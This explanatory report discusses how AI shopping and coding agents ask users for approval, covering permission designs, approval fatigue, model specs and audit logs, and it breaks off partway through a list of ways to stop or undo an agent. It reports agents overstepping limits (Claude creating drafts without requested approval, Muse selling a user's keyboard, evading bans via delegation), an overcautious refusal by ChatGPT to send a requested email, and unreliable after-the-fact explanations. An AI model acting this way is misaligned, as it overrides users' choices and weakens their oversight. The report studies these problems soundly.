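Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy*, part of a pre-launch draft, recommends that the buyer's software stop and ask a person when a purchase exceeds a set amount or involves a new seller. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* gives the example of a company whose agent needs a person's approval for a \$25,000 commitment because the company's threshold is \$10,000. These rules are advisory. The only field the draft requires is the seller's link to its terms, according to Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*.

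The buyer's software can still enforce such a threshold if ordinary code controls the signing key and the agent can't bypass that code. A company could build this protection without the protocol, and a seller doesn't give it to customers by adopting the protocol.

For the concert tickets, the protocol could prove that the seller's terms ruled out refunds or warned of restricted views. That proof might help the seller more than the buyer. It wouldn't show that the user wanted those seats or connect the charge to the original request.

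Legal Context Protocol's *Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent* suggests adding acceptable legal terms to the limits that the user signs under Verifiable Intent. Software could then reject a non-refundable ticket before paying for it. This would answer the objection about budgets better than a record of the terms would, but it is only a suggestion for combining two standards, and merchants would have to publish terms that software could interpret reliably.

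### What people can use now

Muse, a consumer product, already uses one-time cards. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* contrasts Muse with the pizza agent, arguing that an ordinary card number has no spending limit of its own. That is a fair concern about giving an agent an ordinary card, but it doesn't apply to one-time cards. The FCA suggested testing Muse in its sandbox before the British launch, but Meta declined.

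The bank limits in the pizza trial applied to a real order, but the trial was a supervised pilot. AP2 is at version 0.2, and its sample programs use mock payment providers. Its documentation places the delegation of purchases to agents in "the near future". Verifiable Intent is published as a 0.1 draft with working sample code. Mastercard announced it in March and planned to add it to Agent Pay, its system for agent payments, in the following months. The Legal Context Protocol also has a published specification and sample code, but these don't show how many sellers use it.

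Shopping through AI is further along than these standards. This Week in Fintech reports that Santander and Mastercard have completed Europe's first live payment by an AI agent, and that consumers placed more than 120 million orders through Alibaba's Qwen app over the Lunar New Year. Those orders are evidence that people will shop through an AI app, but not that they let it pay without a final confirmation.

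Amazon's auto-buy lets customers set a firm price limit without AP2 or Verifiable Intent. Amazon runs the assistant and the shop and stores the customer's payment method, so it doesn't need to prove the customer's permission to another merchant. The customer relies on Amazon to apply the limit to its own sales.

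## When should an agent stop and ask during a long task?

A payment system can refuse a hotel booking that costs too much, but it will usually accept one for the wrong night. The user could catch that mistake if the agent stops for review at the right moment. If it stops after every step, checking the work may take the user as much effort as doing it. If it stops only at the end, one early mistake can mean redoing nearly everything. Horvitz's rule for acting or asking isn't enough to determine when to stop, because it applies to one decision at a time, and in a long task each step depends on the ones before it.

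Users can also watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users about runs lasting from seconds to several minutes. Ten often watched the agent for errors, though many found the record of its work hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven had switched to other work while they waited, which often broke their concentration. A planned stop would let them leave until the agent needs them.

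### How people look for mistakes

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first observed eight people using commercial agents for five tasks, including planning a trip and filling a grocery cart. For most tasks, participants saw the result only at the end, and they usually handled it in the same order:

1. **Confirm.** They compared the final screen with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it looked wrong, they went back to the beginning and inspected the steps until they found the first mistake.
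3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

The eight participants reached the diagnosis stage in 35 of 40 trials and made a correction in 33. Seven of them disliked checking only at the end, but one also said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

### Choosing where to stop

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that finds the schedule with the lowest expected time. A task has $N$ steps, and step $k$ succeeds with probability $p_k$. Once a step fails, the model counts everything after it as wrong too. Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step $i$ and will next check it after step $j$. The expected time to finish correctly is

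$$T[i,j] = C_j + P_{i,j}V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{i,m}\,\bigl[D_{i,m} + E_m + R_{m,j} + V(m-1)\bigr]$$

Here $V(i)$ is the smallest $T[i,j]$ over all possible next checks, and $V(N)=0$ because nothing remains after the final check. The other terms are:

- $C_j$ is the time the user takes to check the result after step $j$.
- $P_{i,j} = p_{i+1}\cdots p_j$ is the chance that every step since the last check succeeded. In that case, only the rest of the task remains, which takes $V(j)$.
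- $Q_{i,m} = p_{i+1}\cdots p_{m-1}(1-p_m)$ is the chance that step $m$ was the first to fail.
- The bracket contains the cost of that failure. Inspecting the steps up to $m$ takes the user $D_{i,m}$, explaining the correction takes $E_m$, and redoing steps $m$ to $j$ takes the agent $R_{m,j}$. The last term, $V(m-1)$, allows for the agent getting step $m$ wrong again.

Dynamic programming solves a problem by solving its smaller parts first and reusing the answers. Here it starts with the last step, where the only option is to check at the end, and works backwards. For each earlier starting point, it compares the possible next checks and keeps the fastest. Zhou and colleagues leave out the correction time when they compare schedules, because the user has to explain each mistake no matter when they find it.

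### A five-step example

In Zhou and colleagues' example, an agent's five steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, so the chance that it gets them all right is about 0.32. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

If only step 5 remains, the expected time $x$ satisfies

$$x = 1 + 0.15(2 + x).$$

The check takes one unit. There is a 15% chance that the step failed, in which case finding the error and redoing the step take two more units, and the user then has to check again. This gives $x = 1.3/0.85$, or about 1.5. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

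| Work starts or resumes at | Best next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | After step 2 | 7.5 |
| Step 2 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| Step 5 | After step 5 | 1.5 |

An agent starting from the beginning should therefore stop after step 2 and again after step 5. It should stop after step 3 only if the user finds that step 2 went wrong and work resumes there.

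This schedule takes 7.5 units of time on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These times exclude the agent's first attempt and the user's explanations. The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable.

Better agents need fewer checks. If every step in this example succeeded 95% of the time, the best schedule would be a single check after step 5. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps. At a success rate of 70% per step or lower, the model's schedule had a check at almost every step. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the final one remained. When they made a few steps in the middle less reliable, the checks clustered there.

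### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks on the model's schedule and once with a check only at the end. The agent made an error at the same point both times.

The schedule cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred it. It saved 17% in the shopping task, where the agent took longest to redo a step, and 7% in image editing. The schedule saved about 29% when the error came early, made almost no difference when the error came in the middle, and added 4.5% to the completion time when the error came late.

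All of these paired trials contained an error. When the agent makes no mistakes, extra checks only add time, so the average saving in real use would depend on how often it fails. The simulated agent had the error rates of 2025 systems. It got each shopping step right 87.5% of the time, so it would complete all eight without a mistake only about a third of the time. With today's more reliable agents, the model would schedule fewer checks and probably save less time.

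Participants were also sitting at the screen when the agent stopped. The model includes the time a user spends checking, but not the hour an agent might wait while the user is in a meeting. That delay is another reason to limit stops.

### Questions to ask at the start

Some early mistakes happen because the user left something out of the request. Asking about it before the work begins is more useful than a later check. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points while agents worked. They measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

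In one set of tasks, agents whose instructions were missing a goal succeeded 40% of the time if they never learned it. If they learned it a tenth of the way through, they succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as with complete instructions. Learning it 30% of the way through brought success to only 50%, and learning it 70% of the way through didn't help. Learning missing inputs, such as which data source to use, helped for longer, until about halfway through. Some of these groups were small, so the exact cut-off points are uncertain.

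Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These are no longer the newest models, but their timing shows that an agent can ask a sensible question too late for the answer to help.

When booking a trip, an agent should settle the destination, dates and purpose before it compares hotels. It can leave the choice of breakfast until later.

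### A payment needs its own check

The scheduling model assumes that the agent can redo a step it got wrong and lose only time. That fits a shopping cart, where the user can remove the wrong item, but not a non-refundable payment.

Suppose step 5 in the example is paying \$180 for a hotel room. The best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 5, so the user would see the results of steps 3 and 4 only after the agent had paid. The chance that at least one of those two steps went wrong is 23.5%. If a mistake in either step makes the room useless, the expected loss is about \$42.

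Requiring a check after step 4 prevents this if the user notices the mistake. The best schedule then has checks after steps 2, 4 and 5, and the expected time rises from 7.5 to 8.0 units, a small delay for protecting \$180.

A more reliable agent still needs a check before payment. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, the model's only check would come after the payment, even though the chance of a mistake in the first four steps would be 18.5%. The earlier cost formula required 98.9% certainty before the agent booked a room like this without asking. To reach that level over four steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

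Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Developers already use this kind of rule. In 2025, OpenAI's *Operator system card* described a policy requiring safeguards, such as explicit confirmation, for risky actions, including purchases. The safeguards depended on the possible harm and how easily the user could reverse it. In its current guide, OpenAI also tells developers to keep users in control of purchases, and it counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it. An agent booking a flight may therefore need to ask before it enters a passport number, well before it pays.

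### Approval fatigue

Each of these checks gives the user another request to read. Too many requests can lead to approval fatigue, the tendency to approve them without reading. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't prove that its users do this, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

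Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why more than four in five testers approved the command early on. Anthropic published the result to support making its automated reviewer the default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so ordinary users may be more careful. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action refused about 60% of the actions that overreached. But if people miss most dangerous requests even before they tire, sending them fewer requests won't be enough.

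Some users avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, a request didn't make clear what a command would do.

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also show users the agent's approach to the whole task while it is still easy to correct.

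An agent booking a trip could therefore ask for approval twice, once for the plan and once for the exact booking just before it pays. In between, it could compare hotels and fill a cart without asking. Coding tools similarly let an agent act without asking inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that this cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%.

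### What a request should show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security* also found that some products show users little more than "Allow this action?" Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to give users more information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the user can't spot the problem without knowing what went into the file.

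Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
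| The same facts, with the overall consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Adding information produced most of the improvement. The consequence statement may have helped further, but the difference between the last two designs was small enough to be due to chance. People also had more reason to be suspicious here than in everyday use, where far fewer than half of an agent's requests would be unsafe.

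The fullest design took about 17 seconds longer to read than the shortest, or about twice as long. Suppose it also raised the share of wrong purchases that users catch from 45% to 76%, as it did for unsafe requests in this study. For a \$180 non-refundable room with a 10% chance of being wrong, it would save about \$5.50 on average. For an item with the same chance of being wrong that costs \$10 to return, it would save about 31 cents, so a short request may be enough.

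The next table shows what a request for the hotel room might contain if the user had asked for one in New York on 4 July for under \$200.

| Part of the request | Example | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | "A room in New York on 4 July, under \$200" | Whether the agent is still doing the right task |
| Exact action | Pay this hotel for one double room, 4 to 5 July | The hotel, room and dates |
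| Full price and terms | \$180 including tax, no refund | The total cost and whether they can cancel |
| Alternative | The same room with free cancellation for \$196 | Whether the saving is worth the risk |
| If there is no answer | The agent won't book either room | Whether they need to reply now |

When an agent asks the user to confirm a hotel booking, it should show the dates and price from the hotel's checkout page, not from its summary. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, one agent recorded in its activity list that it had selected 4 July when the screen showed 9 July. A request that repeated the agent's record would have hidden the mistake.

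Showing the user an alternative helps when the agent's choice is debatable rather than wrong. In the same study, an agent sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants had trouble deciding whether that was an error. If they had also seen the cheaper hotel, they could have chosen between the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "Modify" button beside "Approve" and "Reject", so the user can correct a detail without making the agent start over. It also suggests marking how easily the user can undo each action.

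A harness is the software around a language model that runs its tools and shows the user permission requests. The harness in Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) puts its own warning above the model's description of a dangerous action, because the model can describe the action in calm language. One of the designs Joshi describes also lets users refuse a request, but not approve it, while their phone is locked. That would suit expensive purchases, because a notification has little room for the refund terms.

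### When nobody answers

Joshi lists three things a harness, the software that runs an agent, can do when a user doesn't answer a request: count the silence as a refusal after a set time, wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder. Joshi noted what five other harnesses did, and four waited indefinitely, though Joshi kept no record of the versions tested. Joshi's own harness never approves or refuses a request on the user's behalf. *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling and recording what agents do, treats a request as refused if the user doesn't answer in time.

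The agent spends nothing under any of these designs, but it may behave differently afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way after a refusal. If an agent takes a sleeping user's silence for a refusal, it might give up on a good hotel and pursue a worse one. The software should therefore tell the agent that nobody answered. Joshi's harness already does this when a user stops a task while a request is still open.

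An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the details of the pending action and lets the agent do other tasks until the user responds. An agent waiting for approval to book a hotel could compare train times, but it shouldn't buy a ticket, because the user may reject the hotel and change the dates.

The offer may have changed by the time the user approves it. *Right to History* checks the agent's permissions again before it carries out a late approval, and OpenAI's sample code checks that a button hasn't moved before the agent clicks it. A shopping agent should also check the price and terms again before it buys. If the user approved a room at \$180 and it now costs \$195, the agent needs a new approval, even though the price is still under the user's \$200 limit.

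A user who expects to be away can choose a fallback in advance, such as "If I haven't replied by 6 pm, book the room with free cancellation". This standing permission needs a price limit, but the user can still cancel the room the next morning. Without such an instruction, the agent should let the \$180 offer expire. Missing it costs the user \$16 if the refundable room is still available, while booking the wrong night could cost them the full \$180.

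## What makes an agent's behaviour visible and predictable?

A user might tell an agent, "If I haven't replied by 6 pm, book the room with free cancellation." Before leaving, they need to know what else the agent can do without asking, such as paying a deposit. While it works, they need to know whether they or the agent controls the booking page, in case they open it on their phone. If they come back at eight and find a booking, they need to know what the agent booked and which permission it relied on.

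Matt Robb had none of this information when Muse sold his keyboard. He had to go through the records with Meta to learn which permission Muse had used.

### How 21 systems turn a user's wishes into rules

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 designs that let users set an agent's permissions, 20 of them from research papers. It classifies each design by how the user states a rule, how the software turns the rule into a form it can check, and how the software then enforces it.

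Suppose a user types "Never book a room I can't cancel". A language model might translate this into a condition that the hotel's "refundable" field must be "yes". When the agent tries to book, ordinary code checks the field and blocks the booking if it has any other value. The translation is the weak point. If the hotel also marks rooms as refundable when it gives only credit towards another stay, the code will work as written but allow bookings the user meant to rule out.

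| Stage | Least user control | In between | Most user control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | The user states nothing | Plain language, or a choice such as "always", "once" or "never" | Any rule, including a program the user writes |
| Deriving the version to check | A model predicts the rule from the request | A model translates what the user wrote | The software uses the user's rule exactly |
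| Enforcing it | The agent is trusted to comply | A model judges each action | Ordinary code or the user checks each action |

More control isn't always better for users, because they have to do more of the work. Most of the rules in Yan's experiment were "ask" rules, which gave participants plenty of control but didn't prevent much of the overreach.

Twelve of the 21 designs are meant to reduce the user's effort, mostly by accepting plain language or by predicting the rules. Eleven use formal rules, written in a language exact enough for software to work out what each rule permits. Twelve enforce rules deterministically, so the same rule applied to the same action always gives the same answer. Deterministic enforcement improves predictability the most, because a model that judges each action may allow an action it blocked earlier.

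Michael and Roesner conclude that no design combines low effort, formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but they list one system, FORGE, under all three headings. In FORGE, users state rules in plain language, a model translates them into a formal policy, and ordinary code enforces the policy unless the policy itself calls on a model. The conclusion may therefore be slightly too strong, though the combination is clearly rare. Even FORGE would depend on the model translating the user's words correctly.

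None of the designs comes with a mathematical proof that its enforcement code works as intended. Michael and Roesner argue that such a proof would be worthwhile, because the enforcement code is a small part of an agent and the rest of the agent would then not need to be as trustworthy.

Only six designs clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Two other designs learn new rules from the user's answers but give the user no way to prevent or reverse what they learn. If a user lets an agent book a non-refundable room once because the trip is certain, the agent could start booking non-refundable rooms routinely.

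Michael and Roesner's survey covers work available by early June 2026, selected to be representative rather than complete. They also found that commercial agents do better than the research designs at letting users change permissions later.

### Five products, tested from the outside

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents using accounts created for the study. They changed the permission settings, asked the agents to do simple tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and then withdrew the permissions to see what happened.

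| Agent | What the user could set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes acted without asking |
| Claude Cowork, for files on a computer | Permission to read or delete files in a folder | Old sessions kept the permission when reopened, and the app had no way to withdraw it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | The user couldn't approve actions in advance |
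| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | The agent opened Gmail in its own browser, which required permission in chat mode |
| Codex, for programming | Approval of each action, or automatic review | Automatic review was off by default, but covered every tool in the session once switched on |

With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Michael and Roesner asked Claude for a draft. Claude created one without requesting approval, and a technical log in the browser listed the action as not requiring it. They infer that a model was reviewing the action instead of the user. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool or disconnecting it.

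The user had asked for a draft, and a draft doesn't commit them to anything, so there was almost no harm. But they could no longer predict from the setting what the agent would do. Someone who had also chosen "Needs approval" for sending emails could reasonably wonder whether Claude might infer permission for that too.

ChatGPT's agent mode was easier to understand but gave the user less control. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for its remote browser or to approve or deny its actions there. OpenAI's earlier safeguards for browser agents relied on the model to request confirmation before risky actions such as purchases. Users who can't see or change the policy for when it does this have to learn it by watching the agent.

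Codex came closest to showing users which system was in charge, because it had a separate switch for automatic review. But a programmer couldn't let the reviewer approve file edits while keeping decisions about network access for themselves.

Michael and Roesner ran these tests on products whose code they couldn't inspect, and at least some of the models have changed. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5, which they had used, from ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. They reproduced the Claude problem on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Their paper cites news from as late as September and mentions no fix, but Claude may behave differently now.

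Similar problems probably exist elsewhere. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, who found that the permission that takes effect can be broader than the one the user selected.

### Mode confusion

Aviation researchers call this kind of mismatch mode confusion. The pilot believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another, so it responds to the pilot's commands in an unexpected way.

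On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 people. A leading explanation is that the pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the descent rate they wanted. The control panel showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the descent rate. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of the descent rate.

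In a 1995 paper, Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that such errors become harder to avoid as automation gains more modes and starts changing between them by itself. For example, an autopilot may switch modes when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude, and the pilot then has to notice the change as well as remember the last setting.

Claude's "Needs approval" setting resembles this second problem. The user had chosen a mode in which they would decide, but the software apparently passed some decisions to a reviewer without telling them. Users can also be confused about who is in control after they take over a task. Suppose a user takes over from the agent on a hotel's website, changes the dates and pauses to check their calendar. If the agent resumes while they think they still have control, it may pay for a room before they have decided.

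Pilots are trained and sit in front of their instruments, but a shopper may be asleep or at work when control changes, so a light on a screen isn't enough. If the user is away, the agent's software needs to send them a message. It should also wait for the user to explicitly hand back a task they have taken over before resuming it.

A test version of Apple's macOS 27.3 shows an indicator when one app controls another through a powerful system permission, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). Apple also split the permission into two narrower ones, and users can require an app to ask each time it needs access.

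Early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss the indicator. One found it annoying for apps they had already approved, such as those that arrange windows on the screen. If such an app keeps the indicator on all day, the user can no longer tell from it when an agent has started doing something. The indicator would be more useful if it showed which app has control and drew attention to changes.

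### What developers ask of the model

Settings and indicators can't cover every situation, so developers also write rules for how the model should behave when its authority is unclear. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version. It describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund.

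Shavit and colleagues proposed that agents start with common-sense assumptions, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money", which the user could override. If a request left something open, the agent would choose the least disruptive way to achieve the goal. It would ask for clarification when the answer might change what it did, though they recognised that too many questions would make it tiresome to use. They also wanted people to approve the most consequential actions, but did not settle how to decide which actions those were.

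An agent might get around a ban by persuading someone else to do the forbidden thing. For instance, an agent that can't make payments could email one of the user's colleagues and ask them to pay.

OpenAI now publishes much more detailed rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI) introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. The additions include a rule against evading restrictions through delegation or indirect action (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*), which covers the email to the colleague.

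The new version also gives an example of agreeing on a task's scope in advance. Before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes limits that include a \$4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, according to Clubic's French report *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. It must stay within those limits even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests, so if the only good hotel brings the total to \$4,050, it has to ask the user.

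An agent should sometimes stop even when an action is within the user's limits. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices below \$5,000 without asking. The model should still stop if the supplier's bank details have changed since the previous month, because a fraudster may have sent the invoice.

In a third example, the instruction is vague. A user tells the model to get a \$150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline will waive it only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It should tell the user that it has failed and ask whether they are willing to pay.

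OpenAI also wants its models to control side effects and tell users about them. Side effects are consequences beyond the result the user requested, such as joining a hotel's loyalty scheme to get a cheaper room. Until October this principle had root-level authority, the highest in the spec. It now has user-level authority, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but suggests it may make little practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

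Another rule that remains at root level requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent that mistook a shop's checkout page for a practice site could spend real money.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that describes how the model should behave and why. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to handle new situations well. Mowshowitz thinks the main contrast is that OpenAI writes principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character and virtue. He thinks the October update widened this gap.

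The constitution asks Claude to weigh the delay when deciding whether to pause for a person. Waiting can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. It should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This approach resembles the cost formula for purchases, though without numbers, and a non-refundable payment would be an obvious place to pause.

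Anthropic's constitution puts Claude's duty not to undermine human oversight ahead of its broader ethics. Claude must not actively undermine an appropriately authorised person who tells it to stop an action, though it doesn't have to obey every instruction. OpenAI's spec also requires its models to support correction and shutdown.

In a separate framework, Anthropic describes an agent that manages a company's expenses and finds that the company is overspending on software subscriptions. People at the company would probably want to approve any cancellations first. The request to manage expenses doesn't settle whether the agent needs approval, and neither would a spending cap, because cancelling a subscription saves money.

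The two companies' rules would often produce the same behaviour for a shopper. Either agent should stop before paying if it notices that the booking is for the wrong night. The rules differ more in what the user can know in advance. A user can tell from "Never spend more than \$4,000" what will happen at \$4,050, but can't tell from "Pause when the harm could justify the delay" whether Claude will ask about a \$60 hotel room that costs \$10 to cancel.

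The same framework describes Claude Code as required to ask before any action that modifies code or systems. Now that the automated reviewer is becoming the default, a user who relied on that description would expect requests for permission that Claude Code no longer makes.

### Fixed rules and judgment

Fixed rules let a user predict what an agent will do. They also make mistakes easier to identify, since a payment of \$5,200 under a \$5,000 rule is wrong whatever the agent's reasoning. But the agent will also follow the rules in cases nobody foresaw. If a rule allows every invoice below \$5,000, the agent would pay one on which a fraudster had changed the bank details.

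Stopping to ask is clearly right in that case. If one in 100 changes of bank details were fraudulent, paying a \$4,800 invoice without asking would lose \$48 on average, while asking costs only the \$2 assumed earlier. But once the company has thought of this case, it can add "ask if the bank details have changed" to its rules and have ordinary code enforce it, so it no longer needs the model's judgment there. That judgment is most useful for problems the rules don't yet cover.

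It is also safer for a model to apply the user's rules too strictly than too loosely. If it stops at an invoice it was allowed to pay, the worst likely result is a delay. If it does something the user said required approval, the user can lose money and can no longer rely on the rule to predict what the model will do. OpenAI's London example permits judgment within the limits but not beyond them. Michael and Roesner found both kinds of error in the products they tested. Claude skipped an approval that the user had requested, and ChatGPT refused to send an email that the user had asked it to send, which contained a phrase that attackers often use.

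A good default would be to let a model's judgment narrow its authority but not widen it, though this has drawbacks. The ChatGPT refusal was presumably a nuisance, and an agent that stops whenever something looks odd will add to approval fatigue. Stopping can also do harm. If the 24 hours run out after the agent has booked the flights to London but before it has booked a hotel, the user may arrive with nowhere to sleep.

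Even OpenAI's examples don't follow this default completely. In one that Clubic describes, a user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they ask for a chocolate fondant, the model checks that they want to make an exception, but if they order cupcakes for their child's class, it should place the order without asking. One could say that the model is relaxing the user's rule, or that it understands the rule never covered cupcakes for other people. An agent could reason the same way about a hotel budget, where a mistake would matter more.

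In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, but that one which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes the choice away from them. OpenAI says the model should raise the point and let the person decide. That works if the person is there to answer, but in a human-not-present purchase they may not be.

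Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The bereavement example seems open to this criticism, since few people would defend inventing a death to save \$150. The trip that runs out of time halfway would be a better test.

The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* raises a different objection to relying on judgment. It argues that people trust professionals with discretion partly because a professional can lose a licence or be sued, while Claude has the discretion without this accountability. Unless a company accepts the liability in the model's place, a user has less reason to accept "I used my judgment" from an AI agent than from a human travel agent.

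Written rules of either kind also predict behaviour only if the model follows them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the new spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI has built to measure the gap. Limits that a user can state exactly, such as \$4,000, are safer if they are also set in the payment system. The model's rules then need to cover only what the payment system can't check.

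### Why a full log isn't enough

Shavit and colleagues recommended giving users a ledger of everything an agent has done. Because a ledger doesn't interrupt the user, it can cover many more actions than approval requests can. But they added that actions the user sees only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those the user approves. An agent should therefore ask before paying for a non-refundable booking, even if the ledger will record it.

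The record can also be too long to follow. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues already expected agents to produce thousands of words of reasoning per action, more than a user could keep up with. Many of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed had trouble following the record even when a run lasted only minutes.

An agent's actions can be recorded without the user understanding them. When Claude created the draft without approval, the browser's log showed that the action had gone ahead with no approval required. Michael and Roesner found this because they were monitoring the log. An ordinary user would have seen a finished draft and perhaps assumed that they had approved it.

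A log can also omit whether anyone authorised an action. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks her company's assistant for viewing access to a customer's usage dashboard. If the assistant uses a shared administrator account, the log will show that an administrator granted the access, but not that Emily asked for it or whether anyone approved it.

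The article's remedy is to record the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and the single action she allowed, submitting one request for viewing access. The record should also state what Emily saw when she confirmed. If she saw only "Allow access?", a later reader shouldn't treat her answer as agreement to anything more specific. The confirmation has to come from Emily, because if the agent can press "approve" itself, the record doesn't prove that she agreed.

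Users may also want to know why an agent did something, which is the hardest part to record reliably. Language models can write out their reasoning as they work, but Shavit and colleagues cite early evidence that models don't always rely on this written reasoning. They expect explanations requested afterwards to be less reliable, because the model is likely to make up a plausible one. When Michael and Roesner asked Claude why it had created the draft without approval, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. That may be true, but the reply is weak evidence of how Claude made the decision.

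Shavit and colleagues suggest having a second model read the log and pick out what needs attention. This would leave the user less to read, although a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could mislead both models. For purchases, ordinary code can do some of this by comparing each charge with the permission given for it and listing those that don't match.

A useful record of the hotel booking could be short: "Booked one double room for 4 to 5 July at \$196. You hadn't answered by 6 pm, and you had told the agent to book the refundable room in that case. Free cancellation ends at noon tomorrow." The software should take the dates, price and cancellation terms from the hotel's confirmation, and the instruction from the user's original message, so that none of these details depend on the agent's memory. It should send the record while the user can still cancel.

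## How can a user stop an agent, take over or undo what it did?

Suppose the user reads that record at eight and sees that the hotel is on the wrong side of town. They have until noon the next day to cancel. But cancelling the room wouldn't stop the agent from arranging a taxi to the hotel, and the agent would still have permission to book another room.

Users need four kinds of off-ramp, because each does something the others can't:

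- Interruption pauses or stops the agent while it is working. The software has to block further actions even if the agent tries to continue.
- Takeover gives the user direct control of the task. The user has to be able to see what the agent has already done, and the agent has to stay out of the way.
- Reversal undoes a completed action or makes up for it. Something has to remain that the user or the agent can restore.
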